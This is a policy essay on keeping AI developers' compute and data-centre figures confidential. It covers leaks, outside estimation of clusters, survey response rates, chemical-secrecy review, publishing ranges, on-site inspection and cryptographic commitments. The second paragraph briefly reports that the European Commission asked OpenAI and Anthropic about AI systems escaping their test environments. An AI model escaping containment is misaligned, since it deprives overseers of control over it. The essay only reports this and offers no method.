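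The EMA found that the thieves had also altered some of the correspondence before publishing it. Even where individual emails were authentic, the EMA said, the thieves had combined messages from different users and added titles. A company whose data is leaked in altered form may have to publish more of its secrets to correct the record. If someone leaked a false utilisation rate for the example company, the easiest way for the company to disprove it could be to release its logs.

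The European Commission is now dealing with its own break-in. Euronews' *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (2026) reported on 19 November that the attack had targeted internal personnel systems. According to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026), the hackers used AI and took names and email addresses from a training website. The Commission hasn't reported any theft from the AI Office. But it first detected the attack on 22 October, the same month it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes from their test environments. Four weeks later, a spokesperson wouldn't say whether the attack was under control.

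If hackers stole compute data, a company could seek damages from the EU. It would have to show that the Commission had committed a sufficiently serious breach of its duty to protect the data, and a successful attack alone wouldn't prove that.

### What outsiders can estimate

A rival doesn't need stolen documents to learn roughly how large a cluster is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the number of chips in a data centre:

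1. Researchers find the site through news reports, company announcements and satellite images.
2. They count the cooling units and their fans, and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove.
3. They convert this into the power available to the computing equipment, and compare the result with permits and company statements. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they often list the backup generators.
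4. They work out which chips the owner probably installed, and divide the computing power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment.

Suppose Epoch AI estimated that the example company's computing equipment could draw 24 megawatts. Its chips use 700 watts each. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 for servers other than Nvidia's, which gives about 1,220 watts per chip:

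24,000,000 ÷ 1,220 ≈ 20,000 chips

The answer matches the company's real count, but the researchers couldn't be sure. By Epoch AI's own analysis, 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that error alone, the company could have anywhere from 14,000 to 28,000 chips.

More evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources that put each building's power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans.

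Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of whole companies from company statements, financial filings and analysts' figures. It puts Anthropic's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1,717,000. The range for SpaceXAI is much narrower, from 551,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says the intervals come from simulations that combine many uncertain inputs, and that some guesswork remains.

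Chip shipments provide another check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an estimate of about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, based on shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented foreign capacity. A second analyst started from the demand for computing and got 2.8 million. The close match is encouraging, but the second analyst acknowledged a good deal of guesswork.

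Companies can also buy estimates. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells them a data-centre model that uses satellite images. When a developer withholds its chip count from the public, its competitors may therefore be able to estimate it better than its neighbours can.

These estimates reduce the value of secrecy, because releasing an official figure does harm only to the extent that rivals learn something new from it. They would probably learn little from SpaceXAI's total capacity. They would learn more from Anthropic's, since the true number could be 29% below the central estimate or 44% above it.

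They also weaken the legal claim, because under American trade-secret law, information isn't a secret if others can readily work it out by proper means. A FOIA requester who disputes the harm from disclosure can cite a dated entry in Epoch AI's database to show what was already public. Seife failed to show that the information was already public.

The example company would have a good reply if it had already published its total compute and the length of its training run. From an outside estimate of 14,000 to 28,000 chips, a rival could then calculate only that the company's utilisation was between 29% and 57%, a range too wide to be of much use. With the official count, the rival could calculate the exact figure of 40%. Releasing the count could also expose other companies, because researchers can use a confirmed number to correct their models, as Epoch AI has already done with its cooling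 model.

A company might also argue that photographing its site from above is improper. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court held that two photographers used improper means under Texas law by photographing an unfinished chemical plant from an aeroplane for an unnamed client. The pictures could have revealed a secret process that the roof would later hide. The argument is much weaker for a finished data centre, whose cooling units stand in the open and appear in images that anyone can buy.

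Satellite images reveal much less about customers. Epoch AI says it sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use, because agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. So the tenant names in an export licence application are still valuable to a rival, even if the size of the building is not.

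## Whether confidentiality produces candid reporting

The candour argument is that companies will tell a regulator more if they trust it to keep their figures secret. Data-centre surveys, a 2021 request to chipmakers and decades of aviation safety reports offer some evidence. But in most of these cases companies also had other reasons to answer or stay silent, such as a threat of compulsion or a trivial fine.

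### What a company weighs

Suppose a company can either report its compute truthfully or understate it. A truthful figure can hurt the company if it gets out, whether through a records request, a lawsuit or a hacker. An understatement can lead to a fine if the regulator discovers it. A company that cares only about money will report truthfully if:

p × F > q × L + G

On the left, p is the chance that the regulator detects a false report and F is the fine. On the right, q is the chance that a truthful report leaks, L is the resulting loss, and G is the company's gain from misleading the regulator, for example by staying below a threshold.

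Suppose, using invented numbers, that a truthful report has a 5% chance of leaking and a leak would cost the company €400 million. The expected loss from a leak is then €20 million. Misleading the regulator would gain the company another €10 million, so honesty costs it €30 million in total. If misreporting has a 10% chance of being detected and the fine is €150 million, the expected fine is only €15 million, so the company misreports.

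| Change to the example | Cost of honesty | Expected fine | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €30 million | €15 million | Misreport |
| Leak risk halved to 2.5% | €20 million | €15 million | Misreport |
| Detection raised to 25% | €30 million | €37.5 million | Report truthfully |
| Leak risk cut to 1% | €14 million | €15 million | Report truthfully |
| Leak risk cut to zero, but detection falls to 6% | €10 million | €9 million | Misreport |

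Halving the leak risk from 5% to 2.5% doesn't change the company's choice, but cutting it below 1.25% would. Halving it does reduce the share of false reports the regulator has to catch to keep the company honest, from more than 20% to a little over 13%.

The last row gives a numerical example of the critics' objection. If excluding outside engineers lowers the chance of detection from 10% to 6%, the company misreports even though nothing can leak.

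The model is crude. It leaves out the chance that a leak would expose a false report, and it gives the company only two options, though a real company could also answer vaguely or not at all. The assumed fine of €150 million is also large, since the AI Act would allow it only for a company with a turnover of at least €5 billion. The surveys below rarely show whether anyone lied, but they do show how many companies answered and what penalties they could have faced for not answering.

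### Europe's data-centre database

European operators had a blanket promise of secrecy before their first reports were due in September 2024. Even so, Schmidt and Joyner found in April 2026 that only about 770 data centres, 36% of those eligible, had reported. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the errors were spread evenly, the database would hold reliable figures for about 29% of what it should cover.

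Sources close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission fears operators might stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if it published each site's figures. Most operators failed to report even with confidentiality, but fewer might have reported without it. The response rate doesn't settle whether the Commission is right, because the EU has never run the database without confidentiality.

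The Commission's fear that operators will stop reporting is as much about enforcement as about confidentiality. A regulator with a list of sites can spot a missing return without any technical skill, so operators could stop reporting only if they expected no serious penalty. Member states decide the penalties. In the model, a company that expects no fine will stay silent if reporting honestly has any downside, even just the time it takes to fill in the form.

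The unreliable 20% doesn't prove dishonesty either. An operator that rents part of a building may have no water meter of its own, and one filling in the form for the first time may confuse the power a site could draw with the power it used.

Germany could offer a better test of whether publication discourages reporting. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 covered data centres of 300 kilowatts or more and required operators to publish much of the information they sent to a national register. If publication discourages reporting, a smaller share of operators should have reported in Germany than in countries that publish nothing about individual sites. But the 36% reporting rate covers the whole EU, and a fair comparison would need a German rate for sites above the EU's threshold of 500 kilowatts. Even then, a difference might come from stricter enforcement or a better list of sites in Germany.

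### Two surveys in Texas

In 2026 Texas ran a voluntary and a mandatory survey of data centres at the same time. The state's Public Utility Commission and Water Development Board sent out the voluntary survey on 2 April, asking about water, cooling and electricity. By June only 28 companies had answered, covering 92 facilities, some of which were unfinished, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas leaders are asking data centers how much water they use* (2026).

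*Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (Hunt, 2026) reports that less than a third of the state's 341 data centres responded to the voluntary survey. That share is uncertain because 341 is the number of data centres on the list for the mandatory survey, and it is unclear how many received the voluntary one. The agencies reopened the voluntary survey for ten days in July and received 155 responses in total, about three-quarters of them from data centres, according to Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*.

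The mandatory survey, which the water board has sent to data centres since 2023, did no better. A third of them answered in 2024. In June 2026 an official put the response rate for 2025 at 17%, and by 26 August about 100 of the 341 data centres (30%) had replied. Both figures appear to describe the survey the board mailed in January. If so, the response rate nearly doubled after the board sent reminders and direct messages, without any new promise of secrecy. Governor Abbott's threat in early August to keep uncooperative data centres off the grid may also have helped.

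The legal duty seems to have added little, perhaps because the penalty is weak. Failure to answer is a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $500, and only local district attorneys can prosecute it. According to Voltgrid News, the federal government expects its proposed data-centre survey to take each respondent 8.7 hours at $94.94 an hour, or about $830. The Texas form is probably shorter, but for some operators the fine might still cost less than a careful answer, even if it were certain to be imposed.

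Texas has no complete list of data-centre operators, so some may never have seen the survey, and officials can't tell which of those that didn't respond were refusing. The commission and the state's grid operator have since recommended a law that would make data centres register with them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*.

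Connie Corona, the commission's executive director, told senators that a significant number of operators had raised concerns about confidentiality. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, suggested that the agencies aggregate and anonymise the answers. Neither said how many more companies would reply if the agencies did so.

The Texas surveys don't appear to have offered protection as strong as CIPSEA's. The same commission was evidently willing to fight for secrecy but couldn't guarantee it, as operators had seen in a dispute over state records. In 2025 it sued the attorney general to avoid releasing figures on crypto companies' electricity use, as The Texas Tribune's *State utility commission sues Texas attorney general to avoid releasing data* (2025) reports.

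At the same hearing, Senator Charles Perry ruled out any confidentiality for water use, because data centres draw on a public resource. At least one large operator, Google, publishes the water use of each of its data centres every year, according to The Texas Tribune.

### What the EIA's surveys add

The federal pilots that began in March 2026 might have shown how operators respond to a statistical agency. The EIA (2026) asked the 196 companies to reply by May and planned to finish a second round in at least three more states by the end of September. Voltgrid News found no published results in late November, so there is no response rate to compare with the one in Texas.

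It is also unclear what the EIA promised these companies. The EIA's *Supporting Statement for Generic Clearance for Questionnaire Testing and Research* (2025), which covers the pilots, provides two versions of the confidentiality notice, one that invokes CIPSEA and one that protects answers only as far as FOIA's exemptions allow.

The same document reports on an earlier voluntary pilot in which the EIA asked utilities how often they cut off customers. It received 201 complete answers and 16 partial ones, while 30 utilities refused and 415 never replied. The response rate was therefore 33%, with outright refusals below 5%. If a third of data-centre operators answered the 2026 pilots, that would be an ordinary response rate for a voluntary EIA survey, and a special fear of disclosure would not be needed to explain why the rest didn't answer.

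The EIA had already tried to survey data centres, in a trial covering 50 buildings as part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings. Respondents to that survey received the CIPSEA pledge, according to the EIA's *2018 CIPSEA report*. The EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that the agency couldn't publish valid estimates for data centres without a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation. The pledge, the strongest secrecy promise in American law, evidently wasn't enough to secure that cooperation.

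For the same survey, the EIA also collected data from the buildings' energy suppliers, which were legally required to respond. *How We Collected Data Using the 2018 CBECS Energy Supplier Survey* (EIA, 2023) reports that 565 of the 610 suppliers (93%) did so. They provided data for 82% of the individual accounts and establishments, and most of the gaps were customers the suppliers couldn't find in their records. Compulsion probably explains part of this success, but the suppliers also had the data in their billing systems and were reporting their customers' energy use rather than their own.

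Agencies that don't ask companies whether they mind publication may sometimes overestimate their objections. In 2017 the EIA received permission to publish state electricity-price figures that it had been suppressing to protect respondents, but it went on suppressing them. When it surveyed independent power producers in the most affected states in 2024, all 19 that replied said that publication would have no impact on them. Most of the five companies it interviewed thought more data could be beneficial. The sample is tiny, and a state average reveals much less than a site's chip count.

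Companies can also challenge the survey itself, a response the model leaves out. In 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but halted the survey after two mining companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters. The companies called the survey rushed and invasive.

### What chipmakers sent Washington in 2021

In September 2021, during the global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers about inventories, production and delivery times. It also asked chipmakers to name the largest customers for each product. The request was voluntary, and companies could mark information as confidential and file a public version without it.

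That offer didn't reassure everyone. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC said it would not hand over its customers' confidential information, and South Korea's government raised similar concerns on behalf of Samsung and SK Hynix. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that she would have no choice but to compel companies that didn't cooperate. She could have used the Defense Production Act, which BIS later used for its survey of AI developers.

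By January 2022 the department had more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker. They were good enough to show that, among companies that buy chips, the median stock of key products had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. But TSMC said that its response contained no customer-specific data, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly withheld such details too. The department appears not to have carried out its threat to obtain the missing details.

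The episode suggests that companies may answer under threat but still leave information out. The department offered confidentiality and threatened compulsion within the same few weeks, so nobody can tell which persuaded companies to reply. The missing customer names are more informative. TSMC's customers compete with one another and expect it to keep their orders secret from everyone, and commentators in Taiwan and South Korea worried that the data would help American rivals such as Intel. A promise not to release the data to the public does not reassure a company that distrusts the government requesting it.

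The same problem could affect compute reports. A Chinese cloud customer named in a BIS licence application has little reason to care whether journalists can read the application, because the customer fears disclosure to BIS itself. American developers may be similarly cautious about describing their clusters to European regulators, as may European developers with American regulators.

### What aviation offers besides secrecy

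Aviation has the best-known system of candid reporting, and it protects people who report with more than confidentiality. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme that offered pilots immunity. It soon concluded that pilots would speak more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

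A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can describe the mistake to NASA, whose analysts may call back with questions. The analysts then remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation but will waive the penalty. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must have acted inadvertently, reported within ten days, and committed no other violation in the previous five years. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year.

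Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year, partly because they feared punishment and press coverage. In 2001 parliament passed a law that required them to report incidents, made their reports confidential and protected them from punishment for what they reported. They filed more than 900 reports in the first year. This is far stronger evidence than anything from data centres, but the law made all three changes at once, so the effect of confidentiality can't be separated from the others.

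Immunity matters because secrecy can't protect a company from the regulator itself. Suppose the example company discovers that it should have notified the Commission of its training run six months ago. A truthful notice now would prove that it missed the deadline. In the model, the possible fine adds to the cost of honesty, however well the Commission guards its files. A rule against fining companies that promptly correct innocent mistakes would remove that cost.

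NASA's aviation reporting system would be hard to copy in full for compute. NASA publishes reports without identifying the people involved, and safety experts can still learn from an altitude error without knowing who made it. The AI Office can't supervise a developer whose name it doesn't know, so confidentiality for compute data has to cover the figures rather than the company's identity. A pilot also usually gains nothing from drifting off course, whereas a developer that undercounts its compute may escape an entire set of obligations, so immunity would reward deliberate undercounting.

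### What developers publish about training compute

Most developers don't publish their compute, so a confidential channel could give regulators information they can't get from public sources. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and ten of the thirteen companies disclosed no key information about their energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

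The average fell partly because the index used new indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But separate research on electricity also suggests that companies disclose little. Of thirteen major data-centre operators examined in 2024, only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, according to ARI. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of their business. ARI wants mandatory reporting but accepts that data protection is a key barrier, and suggests that the EIA anonymise and aggregate the figures before publication.

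A few developers do publish enough to reveal what others guard. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, says that the main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours. It also says that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

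At a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the chips could have performed about 9.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, so DeepSeek's utilisation was about 34%. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster eight-bit format, and its utilisation was lower measured against that format's higher peak. Any competitor can do this calculation. DeepSeek evidently thought the attention from showing how cheaply it had trained the model was worth more than keeping its utilisation secret.

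The other developers don't publish how much compute they used, which is consistent with the argument that confidentiality encourages candour. A regulator that promises secrecy may be the only outsider they would tell. But the index measures only what companies publish, so it can't show whether they report accurately in private. Some may withhold the figure simply because nobody requires it and they see no benefit in publishing it.

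### Changing only the promise

The surveys and reporting systems differ in so many ways that secrecy's own effect is lost among them.

| Reporting system | Duty to answer | Protection offered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre database | Mandatory, enforced by member states | Secrecy for every site's figures | 36% of eligible sites |
| Texas water survey | Mandatory, $500 maximum fine | Apparently only the general records law | About 30% by late August 2026 |
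| Texas water and power survey | Voluntary | Apparently only the general records law | 155 responses |
| EIA pilots, 2026 | Voluntary | CIPSEA or FOIA's exemptions | Not published |
| Chip request, 2021 | Voluntary, under threat of compulsion | Confidential filing | More than 150 responses, some without customer data |
| Danish air traffic control, after 2001 | Mandatory | Secrecy and immunity | More than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 |

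The EU promised much more secrecy than Texas, and the response rate to its mandatory survey was only six percentage points higher. The difference could come from the promise, the enforcement or the lists of sites.

American statistical agencies treat the value of confidentiality as settled. They argue in the Federal Register's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) that most federal surveys are voluntary and that many of the most valuable statistics depend on highly sensitive information, such as companies' proprietary data. Experiments have tested the effect of confidentiality promises on households. In one run for the Census Bureau in the late 1970s, 1.8% of people promised permanent confidentiality refused to take part, compared with 2.8% of those told that their answers might become public. A 1995 review of such experiments by the survey researcher Eleanor Singer and colleagues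 found that promises of confidentiality improved responses slightly, and mainly when the questions were sensitive.

This supports a modest version of the candour argument. The effect on companies might be larger, because compute figures are sensitive, or smaller, because a company's lawyers will read the statute behind the promise of confidentiality and may notice that Congress or a court can still obtain the data. No study appears to have isolated the effect of secrecy on reports about compute or data centres.

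The EIA could run a split-panel test, in which two groups of respondents receive different versions of a survey. Its clearance for pilot surveys already allows this. It could promise one group of data-centre operators full CIPSEA confidentiality and tell the other that it would publish each site's annual electricity use. It would have to assign whole companies to a group, since an operator with ten sites would otherwise receive both messages.

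A pilot with 196 companies would detect only a large effect. If about a third of them replied, a difference of less than 13 percentage points between the groups could easily be chance. The full survey is expected to have 1,400 respondents. If they were all independent, that threshold would fall to about five points, but it would be higher in practice because some companies own many sites. The EIA could check which group answered more accurately by asking utilities for the sites' bills, as it did for commercial buildings in 2018.

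## Rules that keep figures secret but test the secrecy claim

Until someone runs that experiment, lawmakers have to write confidentiality rules without knowing how much secrecy companies need. They can make a company prove that a figure deserves protection, publish a less precise version of it, or keep the sensitive records out of government files. These options let them avoid both keeping every figure secret, as the EU did for data centres, and publishing everything.

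### Justifying a claim and renewing it

American chemicals law shows what happens when a regulator rarely checks secrecy claims. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they make a new chemical. For forty years they could keep most of the notice from the public just by marking it confidential. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of these notices contained a secrecy claim. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the ones it challenged. EPA picked claims that looked doubtful, so the others were probably stronger on average, but its challenges failed so rarely that it should have made more of them.

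GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) noted that EPA thought many secrecy claims unnecessary but lacked the resources to contest them. The Environmental Defense Fund describes an early study that found companies claimed secrecy for at least half of what they submitted. More than a quarter of their "substantial risk" notices, which warn EPA of possible dangers, contained such claims, and 80% of those hid the chemical's name.

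Congress tightened the rules in 2016. A company must now state that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm and that others couldn't easily discover the information by reverse engineering. It must also justify most claims in writing. EPA must review, within 90 days, every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market and at least a quarter of the other claims that need a justification.

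EDF reviewed 667 of EPA's early determinations and found that EPA had approved the confidentiality claims in whole or in part in 97.8% of them, giving the same one-sentence reason 608 times. Schwarz and Denison (2018), also of EDF, requested the public files on about 70 new chemicals and found that EPA often hadn't made companies justify their claims adequately.

EPA has since become much stricter. It had decided 10,693 cases by April 2025, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved every claim it reviewed in 61% of those cases, rejected every claim in 28%, and approved some claims but rejected others in the rest. Subtracting the totals from six months earlier shows that only 150 of the 464 most recent decisions were full approvals. Some companies may have lost because of poor paperwork rather than a bad claim, but the totals don't separate the two.

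The reviews are also slow. EPA had 7,121 cases waiting in October 2024, and over the next six months it received about 1,950 more and closed about 1,440. In a case resembling the dispute over data centres, EPA (2020) released production volumes for individual sites after checking companies' justifications for secrecy, three years after it had published the rest of the data.

Most approved claims now last ten years, and the first expired in June 2026. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) explains that the agency must notify a company at least 60 days before a claim expires. To extend the claim for up to ten more years, the company must apply at least 30 days before it expires. If the company doesn't, EPA can publish the information without further notice.

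Chemical companies fear missing these notices after staff changes, according to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*. They also want to renew claims once per chemical instead of once per document. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that EPA publishes monthly lists of expiring claims and the companies that made them. A company that misses its notice can still check these lists.

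An AI regulator would have far fewer claims to review. BIS expected at most 15 developers to exceed its proposed thresholds. If each claimed secrecy for ten items a quarter, officials would receive up to 600 claims a year and could check them all. Ten years would be too long for training figures. The example company's 2026 utilisation rate would stay secret until 2036, twice as long as under the five-year presumption in *Baumeister*. Chemical industry representatives told GAO in 2005 that they could accept reasserting claims after five years or more. A description of a site's backup power may need protection for as long as the building stands, and the owner could renew that claim.

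Developers could reasonably object that written justifications for secrecy create a new security risk. A good justification explains exactly how a rival or saboteur could use the figure, so it might be more useful to a thief than the original form.

### Review by someone who sees the secret

A reviewer who reads only a company's justification can't tell whether it matches the underlying record. This mattered in a dispute described in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer used EU data-protection law to ask how Dun & Bradstreet had produced the score, and the firm cited trade secrecy.

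The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that withholds information as a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. It also held that Austria couldn't have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer information that indicated very good credit, but according to the Austrian court, the actual profiling had led to the opposite conclusion. No one could have found the discrepancy from the company's explanation alone, just as no one can tell from a plausible compute total what the training logs contain.

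This ruling depends on people's right to data about themselves, so it doesn't directly help a journalist who wants compute data. *Antea Polska* (2022), a case on public contracts, is closer to the journalist's situation. The Court held that a public body can't simply accept a bidder's claim to a trade secret, but must make the bidder substantiate it. Even if the claim succeeds, the body should release the essential content in a neutral form where possible.

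*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) draws on both cases to propose a procedure for the summaries of training data that developers must publish. A developer would have to show that each item it wanted to withhold was a genuine trade secret and that secrecy was necessary. The AI Office or a national authority would decide, giving reasons that a court could review. A developer that won would still have to publish a general description. The authorities would keep a public register of anonymised decisions to discourage excessive claims and help officials in different countries decide consistently.

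The example company could submit its total, chip count, run length and utilisation calculation. The AI Office might then let it keep the chip count secret but not the total, because the total reveals little by itself. The register should record that reasoning without the numbers, because readers could easily guess who owned a very large cluster.

For this approach to work for compute, the law would also have to require publication of compute figures. The AI Act requires a public summary of training data but not of training compute, so rejecting a secrecy claim wouldn't by itself make the figure public. The Commission's one-week objection procedure also tests secrecy claims, but only for documents in a case that may end in a fine.

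Some supporters of review worry more about regulators' access than the public's. Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that companies can use Article 78 to delay regulators, and proposes giving companies 30 days to substantiate a secrecy claim. He overstates the problem for general-purpose models, since a provider that withholds requested information from the Commission risks a fine. But a deadline would also help outside requesters, who lose most from delay. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency*, argues that the Act already gives expert bodies broad access under a duty of confidentiality, but that this works only if those bodies are competent, impartial and able to enforce the rules.

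Reviewing secrecy claims takes staff and time. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* predicts more work for supervisory authorities, and Margoni and King warn that limited administrative capacity could become the bottleneck. The Court took more than two years to answer the Austrian judge, partly because it waited for a related case. An agency can decide faster, but it has a reason to accept secrecy claims. If the AI Office rejects one, it may face a lawsuit from a company whose cooperation it needs, while accepting the claim carries no such risk.

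### Publishing a range or waiting

Officials can sometimes avoid a dispute by publishing a less precise figure. Suppose a rival already knows that the example company used 20,000 chips for 90 days. Running at full speed, those chips could have performed about 1.56 × 10^26 operations. The rival divides the published total by that number to estimate utilisation:

| Published total, in FLOP | Utilisation a rival could infer |
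|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10^25 | 40% |
| 5 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25 | 32% to 48% |
| 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 19% to 64% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 6% to 64% |

A rival learns almost nothing from the third range beyond the usual 20% to 60%. The public can still see that the model is well above the EU threshold, and engineers can use the range to catch a gross undercount. If they estimated 2 × 10^26 FLOP from the model's size and training data, their estimate would be twice the top of the range. The two estimation methods differ by a factor of only about 1.4 on average, so the regulator would have good reason to ask questions.

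They would miss a smaller undercount. Ranges also reveal more when a figure crosses a boundary. If a regulator updated a cluster's range every quarter, a change from "10,000 to 30,000 chips" to "30,000 to 100,000" would show roughly when the owner passed 30,000. Annual updates would reveal less.

An AI regulator should collect exact figures and publish ranges. In some of EPA's chemical reports, companies give only ranges for items such as the number of workers exposed. EPA's *Using the CDR Database* explains that this reduces the companies' paperwork, but ranges also leave the agency without an exact figure to check. The *Model Documentation Form* in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on a model. The Commission could add a column for the public.

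Another option is to publish the exact figure later. After three years, a competitor would learn how efficiently the example company had used a previous generation of chips. Outside engineers could then check the old return, and the Commission would still have time to act on what they found because it has five years to fine a provider.

Delaying publication works badly when people need the figure to make a decision. In The Dalles, publishing Google's water use three years after the council's vote would have been too late to inform that vote.

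### Inspecting records at the company

A regulator that reads records on site and takes no copies has no copies to leak. Bank examiners could still read records on site after the OCC breach, and an AI inspector could open the training logs at the company's office and recalculate the total. The inspector would leave with a short note recording, for example, that the reported figure was accurate to within 5%.

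Nuclear inspectors have a similar arrangement. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, a country can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the country's own premises. The country doesn't have to send a copy, as long as the information stays available there for further examination.

Inspecting large developers would take a modest amount of staff time. Two inspectors spending three days a quarter at each of 15 companies would use a combined 360 working days a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. Visiting 1,400 data centres for one day each would take them a combined 2,800 working days, so a regulator would have to choose a sample.

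The main drawback is that the regulator may be unable to recheck a figure years later. Suppose a former employee reports in 2029 that the example company used 30,000 chips in 2026, not 20,000. The regulator has a note but no logs, the company may have deleted or altered its copy, and the inspector may have left. The regulator can reduce this risk by making companies keep the records for several years, as California does with the unredacted versions of developers' safety documents. If it wanted to impose a fine, it would also have to collect copies as evidence, and those copies would carry the usual disclosure risks.

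The public also loses access, because nobody could use a records request to obtain logs that stay at the company. A requester could ask for the inspector's note, but if it recorded only that the figures were correct, an outside engineer would have nothing to check. Inspectors could at least publish a summary of the method they used and how large an error it could miss.

### Depositing a fingerprint

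With a cryptographic commitment, a regulator can find out whether a company has changed a record without keeping a copy of it:

1. The company saves the record as a file and generates a long random number.
2. It combines them and runs the result through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a fingerprint of fixed length. The fingerprint from SHA-256, a widely used function, is 64 characters long.
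3. It deposits the fingerprint with the regulator, which records the date. The company keeps the file and the random number.
4. If a dispute arises, the company hands over both, and the regulator recalculates the fingerprint.

If the fingerprints match, the company hasn't changed the file. Changing one digit of the chip count would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

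The random number prevents guessing. If the file contained only a chip count below one million, a rival with a laptop could calculate the fingerprint of every possible count within seconds. A 256-bit random number has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try, so the regulator could publish the fingerprint without revealing the count.

A match doesn't prove that the record was true when the company wrote it. If the example company had entered 12,000 chips instead of 20,000, the false record would still match its fingerprint. The regulator still has to compare the record with invoices, chip deliveries or the machines. A commitment also doesn't reveal a training run for which the company deposited nothing. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats verifying undeclared runs as a challenge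 alongside verifying declared ones.

A dishonest company could also deposit fingerprints of several versions and later reveal the most convenient one, or say that it had lost the random number needed to open the fingerprint. The regulator could accept only one numbered deposit per training run and penalise a company that couldn't open it. The regulator would still need the company's total in readable form, because it can't tell from a fingerprint whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

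Commitments would be most useful after an on-site inspection. The inspector would check the logs, watch the company create their fingerprint, and take the fingerprint away. When the former employee came forward in 2029, the regulator could demand the logs and confirm they were the ones the inspector had seen. If the law also required the company to publish its total after three years, the company could deposit a separate fingerprint of that figure, and anyone could then check that the company hadn't revised it.

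### What each side could still object to

Developers' strongest security objection is that figures released separately can reveal more when combined. One official might reasonably release the example company's total this year, and another might release its chip count next year, and the two figures together could reveal its utilisation. To catch this, reviewers would need a record of everything already released about a company, and they would still miss facts that only a foreign intelligence service knew.

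Developers can also point out that a successful secrecy claim doesn't keep a document out of court. In a lawsuit brought by EDF, a judge ordered EPA to produce about 84 unredacted chemical notices under a protective order by 23 March 2026. According to Steptoe, the chemical company Arkema sued to keep its notices from being included, and EPA missed the deadline while seeking a stay. A developer that followed the case might well prefer being inspected to filing documents.

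Transparency advocates could answer that inspections and fingerprints still require the public to trust the regulator, and EDF's early findings show how readily an agency can approve secrecy claims. They could also object that any review procedure lets a company with a weak claim delay disclosure. A data-centre operator could argue for a year that its water use was a trade secret and lose, but still keep the figure out of a debate over its permit.

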